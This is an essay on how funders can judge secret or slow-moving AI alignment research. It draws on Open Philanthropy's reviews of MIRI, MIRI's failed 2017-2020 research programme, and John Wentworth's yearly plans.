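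LessWrong's topic page on logical induction also lists explanations by Mark Xu from 2021 and Alex Flint from 2022. Xu's is weaker evidence of independent understanding, because a MIRI researcher had begun mentoring him in 2020. All of this came more than four years after the paper, much too late for a renewal decision, although an outside review changed one funder's view sooner. Failure to understand a write-up is also less informative than success, because most of Faraday's contemporaries would have made no progress with his notebooks.

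### Graded access

For each finding, MIRI wanted to choose an audience, such as the public, other closed research groups, or groups it trusted to be careful. A sheltered programme can set up similar levels of access in advance.

| Who reads | What they see |
|---|---|
| The team | Everything, including rough notes |
| The outside reader | Every completed write-up, and rough notes if the team agrees |
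| Named reviewers | One write-up each, on a subject they know well |
| The people who vote on renewal | Which questions the team closed or dropped, without technical details, and the outside reader's opinion |
| The public | A short summary, and any results the team has decided to release |

With each level further from the team, people see less of its work. The voters depend on the outside reader's opinion, so a second reader should occasionally check that opinion against the same documents.

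Secrecy also does more harm the longer it lasts. MIRI acknowledged that the longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. Every write-up should therefore carry a date, perhaps a year away, when the team reconsiders who may read it.

Bret Victor uses a simple version of graded access at Dynamicland, a computing research lab. In *progress report 2022* (Victor, 2022), he planned to send a yearly report to friends and funders first and make it public once the lab had a website. Publishing eight years of work properly was taking longer than he had expected, and the report gave funders something to read in the meantime.

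When MIRI (2020) announced that its secret research had largely failed, Soares did not know whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI may have had a detailed internal record of what went wrong. But donors knew only that the work had largely failed, and another group that wanted to try something similar would not have known which mistakes to avoid.

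### Yearly public statements

Some researchers publish an account of their position every year. John Wentworth, who works with David Lorell, has done so since 2021 in a series called "The Plan". He studies natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will settle on the same concepts because of how the world works. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon make it impossible to usefully track where individual molecules are heading. After that, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help a human or a superintelligence predict what the gas will do. Wentworth hopes to find such concepts inside AI systems and use them to give those systems good goals.

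In the first post, *The Plan*, he gave his approach a better-than-even chance of working in time. He expected the field to have a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

In *The Plan* (2022) he reported that the algorithms basically hadn't happened. Theory had advanced faster than he expected and practice more slowly, which he called a potential sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, though he wasn't yet worried. By *The Plan* (2024) he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on an approach, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. This may not be comparable with his 2021 estimate, which was of the chance that his own plan would work. He and Lorell had also spent three to four months on an image editor meant to test the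 theory. It worked badly and taught them little, and he called the project a major mistake.

Few organisations are this frank, but the series also shows how a reader can be misled without any dishonesty. In 2022 Wentworth wrote that an experiment on an image-generating network had worked "quite well", but he had not written it up. When a reader asked about it two years later, he explained that the network was very small and that the experiment had worked about as well as the image-editor project. In 2022 he had been satisfied with any natural change to a picture, but in 2024 he wanted to move one person's head. A page stating the standard for success would have made the two results comparable from the start.

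Reading the posts in order also helps to separate questions that were answered from those that were only renamed. Until late 2023, the biggest problem with Wentworth's mathematics was that it couldn't handle approximation. He then developed "natural latents", which he says basically solved it. He has made less visible progress on what structures form inside trained systems and why. In 2021 he expected results called selection theorems to get him most of the way to his goal. In *The Plan* (2023), he thought that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, had the right picture for this part of the work. In *The Plan* (2025), he called the area wide open and wrote that this theory did not directly answer the central question. The new name may have brought better tools, but the question was still open after four years.

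The 2025 post lists in detail what Wentworth considers settled and what he needs next. It gives no odds of success, no timeline, and no date by which failing to find the next "foothold" would count against the plan. One commenter doubted that natural latents were much progress, but admitted to not having followed the work in detail since mid-2024. Another thought natural latents had improved the understanding of only a few toy cases, but said this was mostly an impression. Public comments like these can point to a weakness, but they don't replace paying someone to work through the mathematics.

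Steven Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (2025) compares the year's work with the plan from his previous review, which makes changes of direction easier to follow. He had intended to move from neuroscience to the technical alignment problem, and he did. A sheltered programme could publish a similar comparison without revealing any results. Even critics of a plan may welcome its publication. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its alignment plan, although they disagreed with the plan.

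### Write-ups that mislead

A team soon learns what its reader likes. If the reader admires theorems, the write-ups will contain more of them, whether or not the problem needs them. Once a year, the funder can ask someone who has never met the team to read the latest write-up without a briefing. If the team agrees, the regular reader can also compare a write-up with a few dated pages of rough notes to see whether it includes the failures recorded there. The entries on what would refute each claim are another useful check. If none of these conditions has been met after six write-ups, the team is probably choosing conditions that pose no risk to its claims.

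AI has made fluent prose much weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose the odds that a programme is on course are one to four, and that a team that understands its subject produces a convincing write-up 90% of the time. If a confused team does so only 20% of the time, a convincing write-up raises the odds to slightly better than even. If AI help raises that 20% to 70%, the same write-up raises the odds only to about one to three. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would deprive good teams of a useful tool. Wentworth expects to need AI for some of his research if time is short, but thinks the main limit will be people's own ability to tell real progress from "slop".

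The reader can test that ability in an hour at a whiteboard, without the document. The author explains the main claim, then the reader changes one assumption and asks what follows. For logical induction, the reader might ask what would happen if the traders had unlimited time to compute. An author who understands the theory will see that such traders could work out facts before the reasoner does and win money from it, which was the flaw in de Finetti's version. Someone who has only polished the text will probably struggle to answer.

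Many write-ups fail because nobody reads them. Length is one cause. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a much shorter account of MIRI's earlier 130-page paper. Another cause is dull content. Victor's lab report began as a list of what had changed during the year. His follow-up email, *Re: progress report 2022* (2023), describes how he tried to answer "so what?" for the list and ended up with an updated research agenda, which he realised was what a progress report should be.

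The funder should pay the outside reader to reply in writing to every write-up within a month, with at least one question that the team must answer in the next version. If two write-ups in a row get no reply, the team should stop writing them until the funder finds a better reader.

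## Commissioning a review from outside advisers

An outside reader who follows a programme for years will get used to its way of thinking. So before the first full review, the funder can also ask several experts who don't follow the programme to judge a sample of its work. The best-documented review of this kind is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. Open Philanthropy explained its decision at length and published many of the individual reviews, and MIRI replied to them in detail. MIRI had not yet adopted its secrecy policy, so most of the work was public, but few people outside MIRI had the background to judge it.

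### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

The review covered five results from the previous 18 months, all from MIRI's theoretical work on how a reliable reasoning system should work.

| Result | Subject | State at the time | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Letting a theorem-proving program reason about its own proofs | Published | 1 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | Good guesses about answers that are too costly to compute | Unfinished draft | 2 |
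| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for mathematical statements that respect the logical links between them | Finished | 2 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning to predict calculations whose answers may arrive very late | Finished | 2 |
| Logical induction | The theory described in the last section | Confidential, not yet written up | None |

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano (who later founded ARC), Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also hired eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student), although the assignments it describes account for only seven of the eight. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's officer for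 AI risk, and both wrote reviews.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's research might make AI safer. At the end, he and two colleagues spent a whole day comparing impressions with the four advisers.

The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email from Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation. Beckstead wanted the reviewers to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. He wanted the advisers to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and then whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI.

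### What the reviewers concluded

The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for AI safety. Some thought that solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion on relevance particularly tentative, but that conclusion deserves more weight now because deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems.

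The reviewers found the progress nontrivial but unimpressive, with two exceptions. The paper on HOL impressed its outside reviewer, and *Optimal Predictors* received very mixed reviews. After discussing the papers with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total progress to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

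Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows why relevance and progress should be judged separately. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. They expected AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb, and so thought a problem about systems that reason by proving theorems would probably never arise. Averaging the two opinions would have made the paper look mediocre, which neither reviewer believed.

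The evidence on difficulty was weaker. One outside reviewer of the paper on delays thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The first also listed nine related works and said an existing framework would have been enough, while the second thought the setting so new that the paper had nothing to build on. Neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* estimated its difficulty. The comparison with a graduate student therefore sounds more exact than the published reviews justify, although the advisers had also seen other reviews and had talked for a day.

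### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to close much of its funding gap and hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it had doubts about the research.

Many of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI a grant at all had little to do with the five results. MIRI had explained the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was working on it. Its support might bring more researchers and more varied ideas into the field, and it had recently started a second line of research closer to machine learning. Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they should get something for that. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, so the verdict might be wrong.

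Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the amount that best signalled its attitude. A donor who treated the $500,000 grant as a rating of the research would therefore have misread it. A funder who also pays for past services or for taking part in a review should state those sums separately.

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. At the second review, it would probably want a stronger and more easily checked case for the relevance of the theoretical work, impressive results from the machine-learning work, or some other new benefit. The last option is so broad that MIRI would almost certainly have had something to offer under it.

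### MIRI predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed

Before anyone saw the reviews, Beckstead had asked MIRI for its predictions and invited it to say if the exercise was a waste of time. MIRI answered that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed unless they talked with its researchers far more than the schedule allowed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky said, in comments that Soares published with his own, that he expected the ideas that eventually help with AI safety to have very simple cores. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with these ideas themselves. He took a difficult proof from MIRI as a sign that its researchers were still confused. If he is right, a reviewer who judges results by how hard they were to obtain may rate the best work lowest.

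If MIRI was right, a lukewarm review is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose the odds that a programme has made real progress are 1 to 4, and that a reviewer will be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. A lukewarm review then lowers the odds only to 1 to 4.5. An enthusiastic review, which is twice as likely if the progress is real, raises them to 1 to 2. The funder should do this calculation before hiring anyone, because a review isn't worth paying for if its most likely result wouldn't affect the decision.

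However, a programme that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction, so a funder needs to test it. Soares had given percentages for how the outside reviewers would rate each paper. He gave the HOL paper a 10% chance of a "good" review, and its only outside reviewer praised it highly. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 60% chance of a "meh", which fairly describes both its reviews. For the paper on delays he gave "meh" 57% and "bad" 35%, and both reviews were bad. Adding up the squared errors over the three possible ratings gives an average score of 0.66 for these five reviews, where lower is better. Giving each rating a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.67. He was roughly right to expect lukewarm reviews in general, but his predictions for individual papers were about as accurate as guesses. However, this is a small sample, and someone else might grade the reviews differently.

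Soares had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several gaps in the central proof of the paper on delays. The reviewer wrote that nobody could yet establish whether the results were valid, though the proof could probably be repaired. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. So outsiders can find mistakes in a result even if they cannot tell whether it matters.

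MIRI's claim that reviewers mainly needed more discussion had less support. Dewey had many conversations with MIRI's staff during his 100 hours, and Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced that the research was valuable. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That may mean people agree with MIRI once they understand its work. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people who already find a research programme promising are more likely to collaborate with it.

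A funder can test Yudkowsky's argument more directly when a reviewer says a student could derive a result in two days, by hiring three students to try for two days each. The students should start from the original confusion, because MIRI thought that stating a problem precisely was much of the achievement. If all three find the right question and answer it, the result was easy. If they all fail, the reviewer was probably judging with hindsight.

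### How donors read the review

A donor who gave to MIRI for the first time soon afterwards agreed with parts of the review but called its assessment of progress "quite unfair". He thought MIRI's main achievement was stating vague problems in technical terms, after which the solutions might be easy. He also thought the remark about supervision was confused, because supervisors can speed up a student in an established field much more easily than they can speed up someone trying to found a new one.

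One of the reviewers replied that they had not judged MIRI by counting papers and had cared a lot about whether it was building useful theory. The published reviews support him. For example, the first outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* thought the theorems seemed correct but gave Open Philanthropy five reasons to doubt that the paper's definitions suited the problem. The donor accepted that he had underestimated this part of the review.

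In a separate forum discussion, a sceptic argued that the review was more damaging than MIRI's supporters admitted, because it had found that the research probably would not help much with AI risk and was also unimpressive on its own terms. He thought that if well-disposed experts could not see the value of the work after so much effort, the most likely explanation was that it had little. Soares replied that MIRI had picked the papers to illustrate ideas that led to logical induction, not for their difficulty. He said the proof in the paper on delays had taken less than a week.

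Soares also admitted that he had explained the research badly. Halfway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI meant, and the document revealed many misunderstandings. This makes Dewey's 100 hours somewhat weaker evidence against MIRI. A reviewer should write such a summary in the first week and have the team correct it.

The sceptic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost.

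### One review and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated the researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

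Another reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It said that it would not normally make such a grant based on one review, and that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. But it now had a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

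One reviewer's opinion can reasonably change a decision when success would be worth a great deal. Suppose a programme needs a 2% chance of success to justify its remaining cost. Twelve reviewers put the chance at 1% and a thirteenth puts it at 30%. The average is 3.2%, so the funder should continue, even though twelve reviewers think the chance is too low. If the funder used the median instead, the programme would end.

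Using the average is risky because most programmes can find one admirer. In the earlier example, an enthusiastic review from a single reader doubled the odds of real progress, from 1:4 to 1:2. Suppose the funder instead asks up to thirteen people, one after another, stopping when somebody is enthusiastic. A programme that has made progress will find an admirer 95% of the time, and one that hasn't will find one 75% of the time. If the funder knows only that somebody was enthusiastic, the odds rise only to about 1:3. The funder should therefore decide how many people to ask before starting, and count all their answers.

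The 2017 reviewer had new evidence to assess, because none of the outside reviewers in 2016 had seen logical induction. But Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or publish the review, so other donors could not tell how much of the enthusiasm was about AI safety and how much was about the mathematics. A review of a finished result also gives only limited information about what the team will do next, and the research that MIRI began that year largely failed.

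A more cautious funder would have asked two more people of similar standing to read the same paper before deciding. At £600 a day, two weeks of work from each would cost £12,000 in total, which is a small amount to spend on checking a decision worth millions.

### Choosing the work and the reviewers

MIRI and Open Philanthropy both influenced the choice of papers in 2016. MIRI proposed results it considered noteworthy, and Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write. Soares had thought of *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays as a single result, interesting mainly because their two methods turned out to be hard to combine. He had also listed a paper on another problem and thought it had at least a 40% chance of impressing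 outside reviewers, but it was not among the five.

For the hypothetical programme in the earlier sections, the lead could choose three write-ups that show the team's best work, and the outside reader could draw two more at random to check whether that work is typical. The lead should add a page explaining what each piece is meant to demonstrate and how the pieces fit together, so that the reader doesn't review part of an idea without the rest.

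Finding competent reviewers who have no stake in the work is hard. If only about 20 people in the world could start a project like the one on HOL, many of them will know the team or compete with it for money. The funder might choose two people from closely related research who have never worked with the team, and two strong researchers from a neighbouring field who are paid for enough time to learn the background. The project lead can object to one reviewer, with reasons, but shouldn't choose any. A former collaborator can help by explaining the team's ideas to the reviewers, but shouldn't give a verdict.

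One group of advisers should judge relevance and another should judge progress. The first group needs to know how companies build AI systems, and can assume that the research succeeds. They then estimate the steps, listed in the original terms, that would remain between a result and safer AI. They don't need to read proofs, so they can do this even when the details are secret.

### Discussion, secrecy and disagreement

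MIRI was probably right that a few days of reading is too little to judge work like this. But long conversations with a persuasive lead can win over a reviewer for bad reasons. The funder should collect a written verdict from each reviewer before any discussion, and another afterwards. A reviewer who changes their mind should write down the argument that persuaded them, so that someone who has never met the team can check it.

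In 2016, after talking to the other reviewers, one of the advisers added a note to his review of the paper on delays. The note explained an argument for the paper's relevance that he had not appreciated before. He kept his original guesses about MIRI's motives above the note, so readers can see what the discussion added.

Logical induction, the result MIRI was proudest of, had the fewest reviewers because it was still confidential and nobody had written it up. MIRI might have received more money in 2016 if two outsiders had read a rough version in confidence. The terms of a sheltered programme should require that any confidential result the lead wants to count at a review be written up and read by at least two outsiders.

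Reviewers should also submit sealed probability estimates before they meet, because after a day in one room they may move towards the most confident speaker. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers disagreed about relevance and that Christiano was the most optimistic, but it did not say how far apart they were. If a report lists every estimate, such as 1%, 1%, 2% and 30%, the funder can see that someone has either seen something important or made a mistake, which an average of 8.5% would hide.

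The team under review needs a chance to reply before the funder decides. MIRI wrote its comments on the reviews after Open Philanthropy had made its decision. One reviewer had asked why the paper on delays did not use a simple standard method of combining forecasts. MIRI's Nate Soares answered that the paper includes an example built to make that method fail. The funder could have checked this in an afternoon. Two weeks for a written reply, and one more for the reviewers to amend their verdicts, would be enough to catch most errors like this.

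A review on the scale of the 2016 one would cost the invented programme about £28,500, or about 1% of the £3 million that the funder will have spent by month 36. This assumes 47.5 days of work at £600 a day: about 12.5 days for the 100 hours of study, 16 for eight outside reviewers working two days each, 12 for four advisers working three days each, and seven for a one-day meeting of seven people. The team's time is extra and may cost more, since MIRI spent several times as much effort on the process as charities usually do in comparable reviews. The work should start around month 30 to leave time for discussion and replies.

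### A standing panel

Biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) know from the start when its panel will review them and what they must submit. Open Philanthropy had to work out its procedure during the review, and afterwards it and the group it reviewed still disagreed about what the papers had been for.

A standing panel can also compare a programme with others it has reviewed. A panel that has reviewed thirty research programmes, each three years after it began, knows how much a typical one has achieved by then. The reviewers of MIRI had no such comparison group and instead compared MIRI with a hypothetical graduate student. The funder of a single sheltered programme cannot build up this experience alone, but several funders could share a panel and its records of earlier verdicts. The panel could also use those records to check which of the programmes it praised later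 succeeded.

However, a permanent panel will develop tastes, and research leads will learn to satisfy them. HHMI's panel also judges published papers in established fields, where most of its members will agree on what good work is. For alignment theory, the funders should keep the panel's rules and records permanent but replace perhaps a third of its members each year.

### Large donors who vouch for secret work

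Small donors cannot commission such reviews. In 2018 Larks suggested that large donors could read an organisation's secret research and vouch for it to small ones. Open Philanthropy had come close to doing this in 2016, since Dewey and Christiano heard about logical induction in confidence while other donors could read only the published explanation of the grant.

When outside advisers review a programme, only a handful of people see the dangerous details, and one careful review can serve hundreds of donors who could never spend 100 hours reviewing it themselves. A large donor also has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to do the work properly.

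But the 2017 grant also shows how little information can reach small donors. They had to trust the anonymous researcher's judgement, Open Philanthropy's choice of researcher and its summary of an unpublished review. Small donors who copy a large one provide no independent check, so if all of them had followed Open Philanthropy, one person's opinion would have determined nearly all of MIRI's funding.

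Other donors may also misread what a large donor does. MIRI's fundraiser in late 2016 was running well behind those of earlier years. Soares did not know why, but he wondered whether donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over the funding or believed that it wanted them to give less. A large donor that vouches for a programme should explain what it thinks others should do, because they cannot tell from the size of its grant.

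A large donor can also become too invested to report impartially on a programme. If it has paid half of the programme's costs for three years, a negative report would embarrass its own staff. Small donors could protect themselves by jointly paying for one additional reader, whom they choose without the large donor's involvement. If 200 donors each gave £60, they could pay for 20 days of an expert's time at £600 a day.

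The large donor and this reader could each publish a page that reveals nothing about the research itself. It would list how many people had read the secret work and for how long, what they had not been allowed to see, their separate estimates of relevance and progress, and any past connection with the team. A small donor would still be trusting strangers, but would know how many had read the work and whether they agreed with each other.

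## Telling stagnation and drift from slow progress

Outside reviews are rare, and a sheltered programme may go a year or more between them without reaching any of its milestones. The funder then has to work out whether the research is slow, stuck or no longer about the original problem. These look much the same from outside, because in every case the staff are busy and the research lead is hopeful.

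### How much a quiet year proves

In an invented example, a funder gives an approach a 20% chance of being viable. A team with a viable approach has a 50% chance of reaching a certain milestone in any one year. A team with a hopeless approach has a 10% chance, because it may get lucky or find a loophole. After *n* years without reaching the milestone, the chance that the approach is viable is

(0.2 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ).

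This is about 12% after one miss, 7% after two and 4% after three.

If the milestone is instead so hard that even a viable approach has only a 15% chance of reaching it each year, three misses leave the chance of viability at about 17%, and it would take 31 misses in a row to bring it down to 4%. The funder sees the same three years without results in both cases, but a lack of results is informative only if viable work would probably have produced some by then.

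A milestone that viable work rarely reaches is also poor evidence when the team does reach it. Reaching one within a year would raise the chance that the work is viable from 20% to only 27%, compared with 56% for a milestone that viable work reaches more often.

The calculation assumes that earlier misses don't change a viable approach's chance of success in later years, which is too harsh on some programmes. Suppose half of all viable approaches are quick, with a 90% chance of reaching the milestone each year, and the other half are slow, with a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, so one miss lowers the chance of viability to 12%, as before. But three misses lower it only to 11%, instead of 4%, because the first miss rules out most of the quick approaches and further misses can't distinguish a slow viable approach from a hopeless one. A funder who thinks that viable work might be slow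 should therefore give weight to the first miss and expect to learn little from the next two.

Before the year starts, the lead and the outside reader should each write down how likely the team is to reach the milestone if the approach is viable, and how likely if it isn't. After a miss, even an honest lead will easily think of reasons why good work would have taken longer.

Even strong evidence of failure may not justify ending a programme. If success would be worth fifty times the remaining cost, the programme is worth continuing until its chance of success falls below 2%, which takes five misses in the first case.

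### MIRI's new research, 2017 to 2020

MIRI's leaders reported on its secret research throughout a quiet period of about three years. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new directions alongside its existing theory. It planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, mostly software engineers. It also warned them not to expect immediate success, since most of what it tried would not work.

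*2018 Update* (Nate Soares, 2018) describes three themes in MIRI's research. The most ambitious was to find a new foundation for machine learning. Engineers train today's networks by gradient descent, adjusting millions of numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves the output. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be as widely useful but that people could understand and direct from the start. It also hoped to learn how to make parts of a system's thinking transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. The staff would build programs to test their intuitions. A forerunner of this work had begun about three years earlier, and Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

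| Report | MIRI's view of the new research | Research staff | Spending on all activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Just starting | Plans to hire about ten in two years | About $1.9 million in 2017 |
| May 2019 | Steady and significant, but slower than it would like | Three hired | $3.75 million in 2018 (planned: $2.8 million) |
| December 2019 | Steady, but with disappointing concrete results | Eight hired and a ninth on the way, for a team of 20 | About $6 million in 2019 (planned in 2017: $3.5 million) |
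| December 2020 | Largely failed | Some leaving, others changing projects | Slightly over $7.4 million in 2020 |

MIRI's spending roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020 while its reports became gloomier. However, the totals include theory, recruitment, new offices and, in 2020, moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI did not publish the cost of the new research alone.

In the December 2019 report (MIRI, 2019), Soares told donors that he felt less confused each week than the week before. The team would stare at a difficulty for hours, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes they noticed that three seemingly unrelated problems all needed the same tool, such as order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison. But he had expected exciting results sooner, and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion instead.

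A year later, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. According to MIRI, this was partly because they thought powerful AI might arrive before research at this pace could help, so they preferred to look for something with a better chance. They did not claim that progress had stopped. It can be right to end a programme that is still making progress if it will finish too late to be useful.

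Soares could not tell which of three causes was to blame, and each would call for a different response. If the team had made mistakes, a better-organised group might try again. If the problem was just hard, the same work might succeed with more time. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the work.

MIRI set out to build software that would test its intuitions, yet its leader, Soares, ended up unsure whether those intuitions were wrong. A team can make this less likely by deciding in advance what each kind of failure would look like. If the software never ran well enough to test the idea, the execution was at fault. If the idea worked in simple cases but failed in harder ones, the most likely cause is the difficulty of the problem. If the software worked as designed and the results contradicted the theory, the theory is probably wrong. MIRI may have recorded all of this privately,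 but if so, the record did not settle the question for Soares.

### What an informed outsider could have seen

Outsiders could follow one public promise, a paper on the tiling problem, which asks how a reasoning system can justifiably trust a successor that reasons in the same way. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had found a solution to the original version while working mainly on the new research, and gave it as an example of useful connections between lines of work. A few days later, MIRI (2018) described some of its public results as relatively small compared with his forthcoming tiling paper and another paper on how a trained system might acquire goals of its own. The other paper came out in 2019. The tiling paper was still forthcoming in May 2019, and MIRI did not list it among its main write-ups in December 2019 or December 2020.

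This was a weak warning, because Soares had written in 2018 that the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and that he was not putting much time into writing papers. But a donor could reasonably have asked to see the proof, or asked whether someone outside MIRI had checked it.

In May 2019 MIRI called progress slower than it would like but in line with its high expectations. That December it called progress slower than expected. By then it had stopped publishing graded forecasts, so donors had no numbers to compare.

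In the December report, Soares also told donors that he expected exciting results "reasonably soon", but added that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. A quiet 2020 would be bad news if results were due soon, but would mean very little if years of silence were normal. Both statements may have been sincere and correct, but because they came without a date or a probability, nothing that happened in 2020 could count against the programme. Meanwhile, MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

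An informed outsider at the end of 2019 could therefore have become somewhat more doubtful, but could not have known the research would fail. The most useful thing to ask for was a list of the results MIRI had expected by then. Such a list may have existed in some form, because Soares had written in 2018 that many people at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would show progress. If he had given a trusted reader a sealed list of those feats, the reader could have counted in 2019 how many the team had achieved.

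The leaders deserve credit for announcing the failure. Nobody outside could have found out, they had received plenty of money that year, and Soares had publicly predicted success 12 months earlier. They could have gone on reporting steady progress for some time. Instead they switched to other work themselves and did not hold a fundraiser while their plans were unsettled. Some staff still hoped to rescue the project, and MIRI let them try. Even so, a donor's impression would have depended on which account they read, because in its newsletter that month MIRI mentioned only "less concrete progress than we expected" and a plan to scale back.

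A change in working conditions may explain when MIRI decided to leave its 2017 research. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to quieter places and lived and worked in small groups. They reported getting answers faster and running more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their plans. MIRI described leaving the 2017 research as the biggest change of direction that resulted. The same experiments might have exposed the trouble a year or two earlier. A lead can ask each half-year which single experiment would most change the plan, and run that one first.

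### How MIRI explained it later

MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. It had begun scaling back its research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it began moving towards governance research and warning the public. By 2024 it was arguing that governments should suspend the most advanced AI research.

This explanation doesn't resolve Soares's uncertainty. If the whole field was too slow, difficulty looks like the main cause, but a project in a struggling field can still be badly run or rest on a wrong theory. When a team shifts from explaining a failure by its own work to explaining it by the whole field's, the broader account may be true, but a funder should be a little wary because it is easier for the team to accept.

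The change also reached MIRI's older theoretical work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that MIRI had closed his team, Agent Foundations. Taking part in that decision, and later applying for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. Closing a team therefore doesn't always mean that its work went badly.

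The same employee thought that MIRI's private estimates of its chances of success had been fairly well calibrated, but outsiders can't check this because nobody has published the estimates. The employee also thought that small, clear projects had worked out more often than large or vague ones. They placed the failed ambitious push in 2020 and 2021, which doesn't quite match the programme that began in 2017, so they may have meant its last phase or something else.

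### Signs of stagnation

A funder can learn a lot from how the lead's estimate of when the next important result will arrive changes over time. Suppose that in month 6 a lead expects it in month 18, in month 12 expects it in month 22, and in month 18 expects it in month 26. The remaining wait has fallen from 12 months to ten and then to eight, so the work is progressing slowly, and at that rate the result will arrive around month 42. If another lead, asked at the same points, says month 18, then month 24, then month 30, the wait is still 12 months and the team is no closer to the result.

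Other signs are less direct, and each has an innocent explanation.

A stuck team often keeps redescribing its problem, but better descriptions are also the main product of research like MIRI's. When MIRI's researchers noticed that order theory suited three different problems, they may have made a real discovery. The reader could have tested this by asking them to predict a fourth problem it would suit. If a team has adopted four new descriptions since it last answered a question, it is less plausible that the descriptions are progress.

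Building tools can also displace research. MIRI blamed part of its slow progress in 2018 on the usual difficulties of software development. It had reason to build its own tools, because it wanted to test ideas quickly and nobody sold software for that. It also hired Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who aimed to create languages that are both fast and reliable. This work was valuable, but it could easily take years without answering a question about alignment. The reader can record how long the team takes to get from an idea to a test of it. Good tools should shorten this time, say from eight weeks to two. If it hasn't fallen after a year of building, tool-building has replaced the research.

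Excitement about hiring is perhaps the easiest sign to misread. It may well mean that a team has no results to be excited about. MIRI's reports gave precise numbers for recruits and workshops, and almost none for the new research. But MIRI had decided not to disclose that research, so hiring was one of the few things it could describe in detail. It also believed that the new work could use many engineers, whereas its older theory had needed a rare kind of mathematician. To judge whether excitement about hiring reflects a lack of results, the funder can ask what the last three recruits made possible, and whether the lead would still want to continue if the team could never grow. A lead who thinks the work is hopeless at its present size is in effect proposing a different and more expensive programme.

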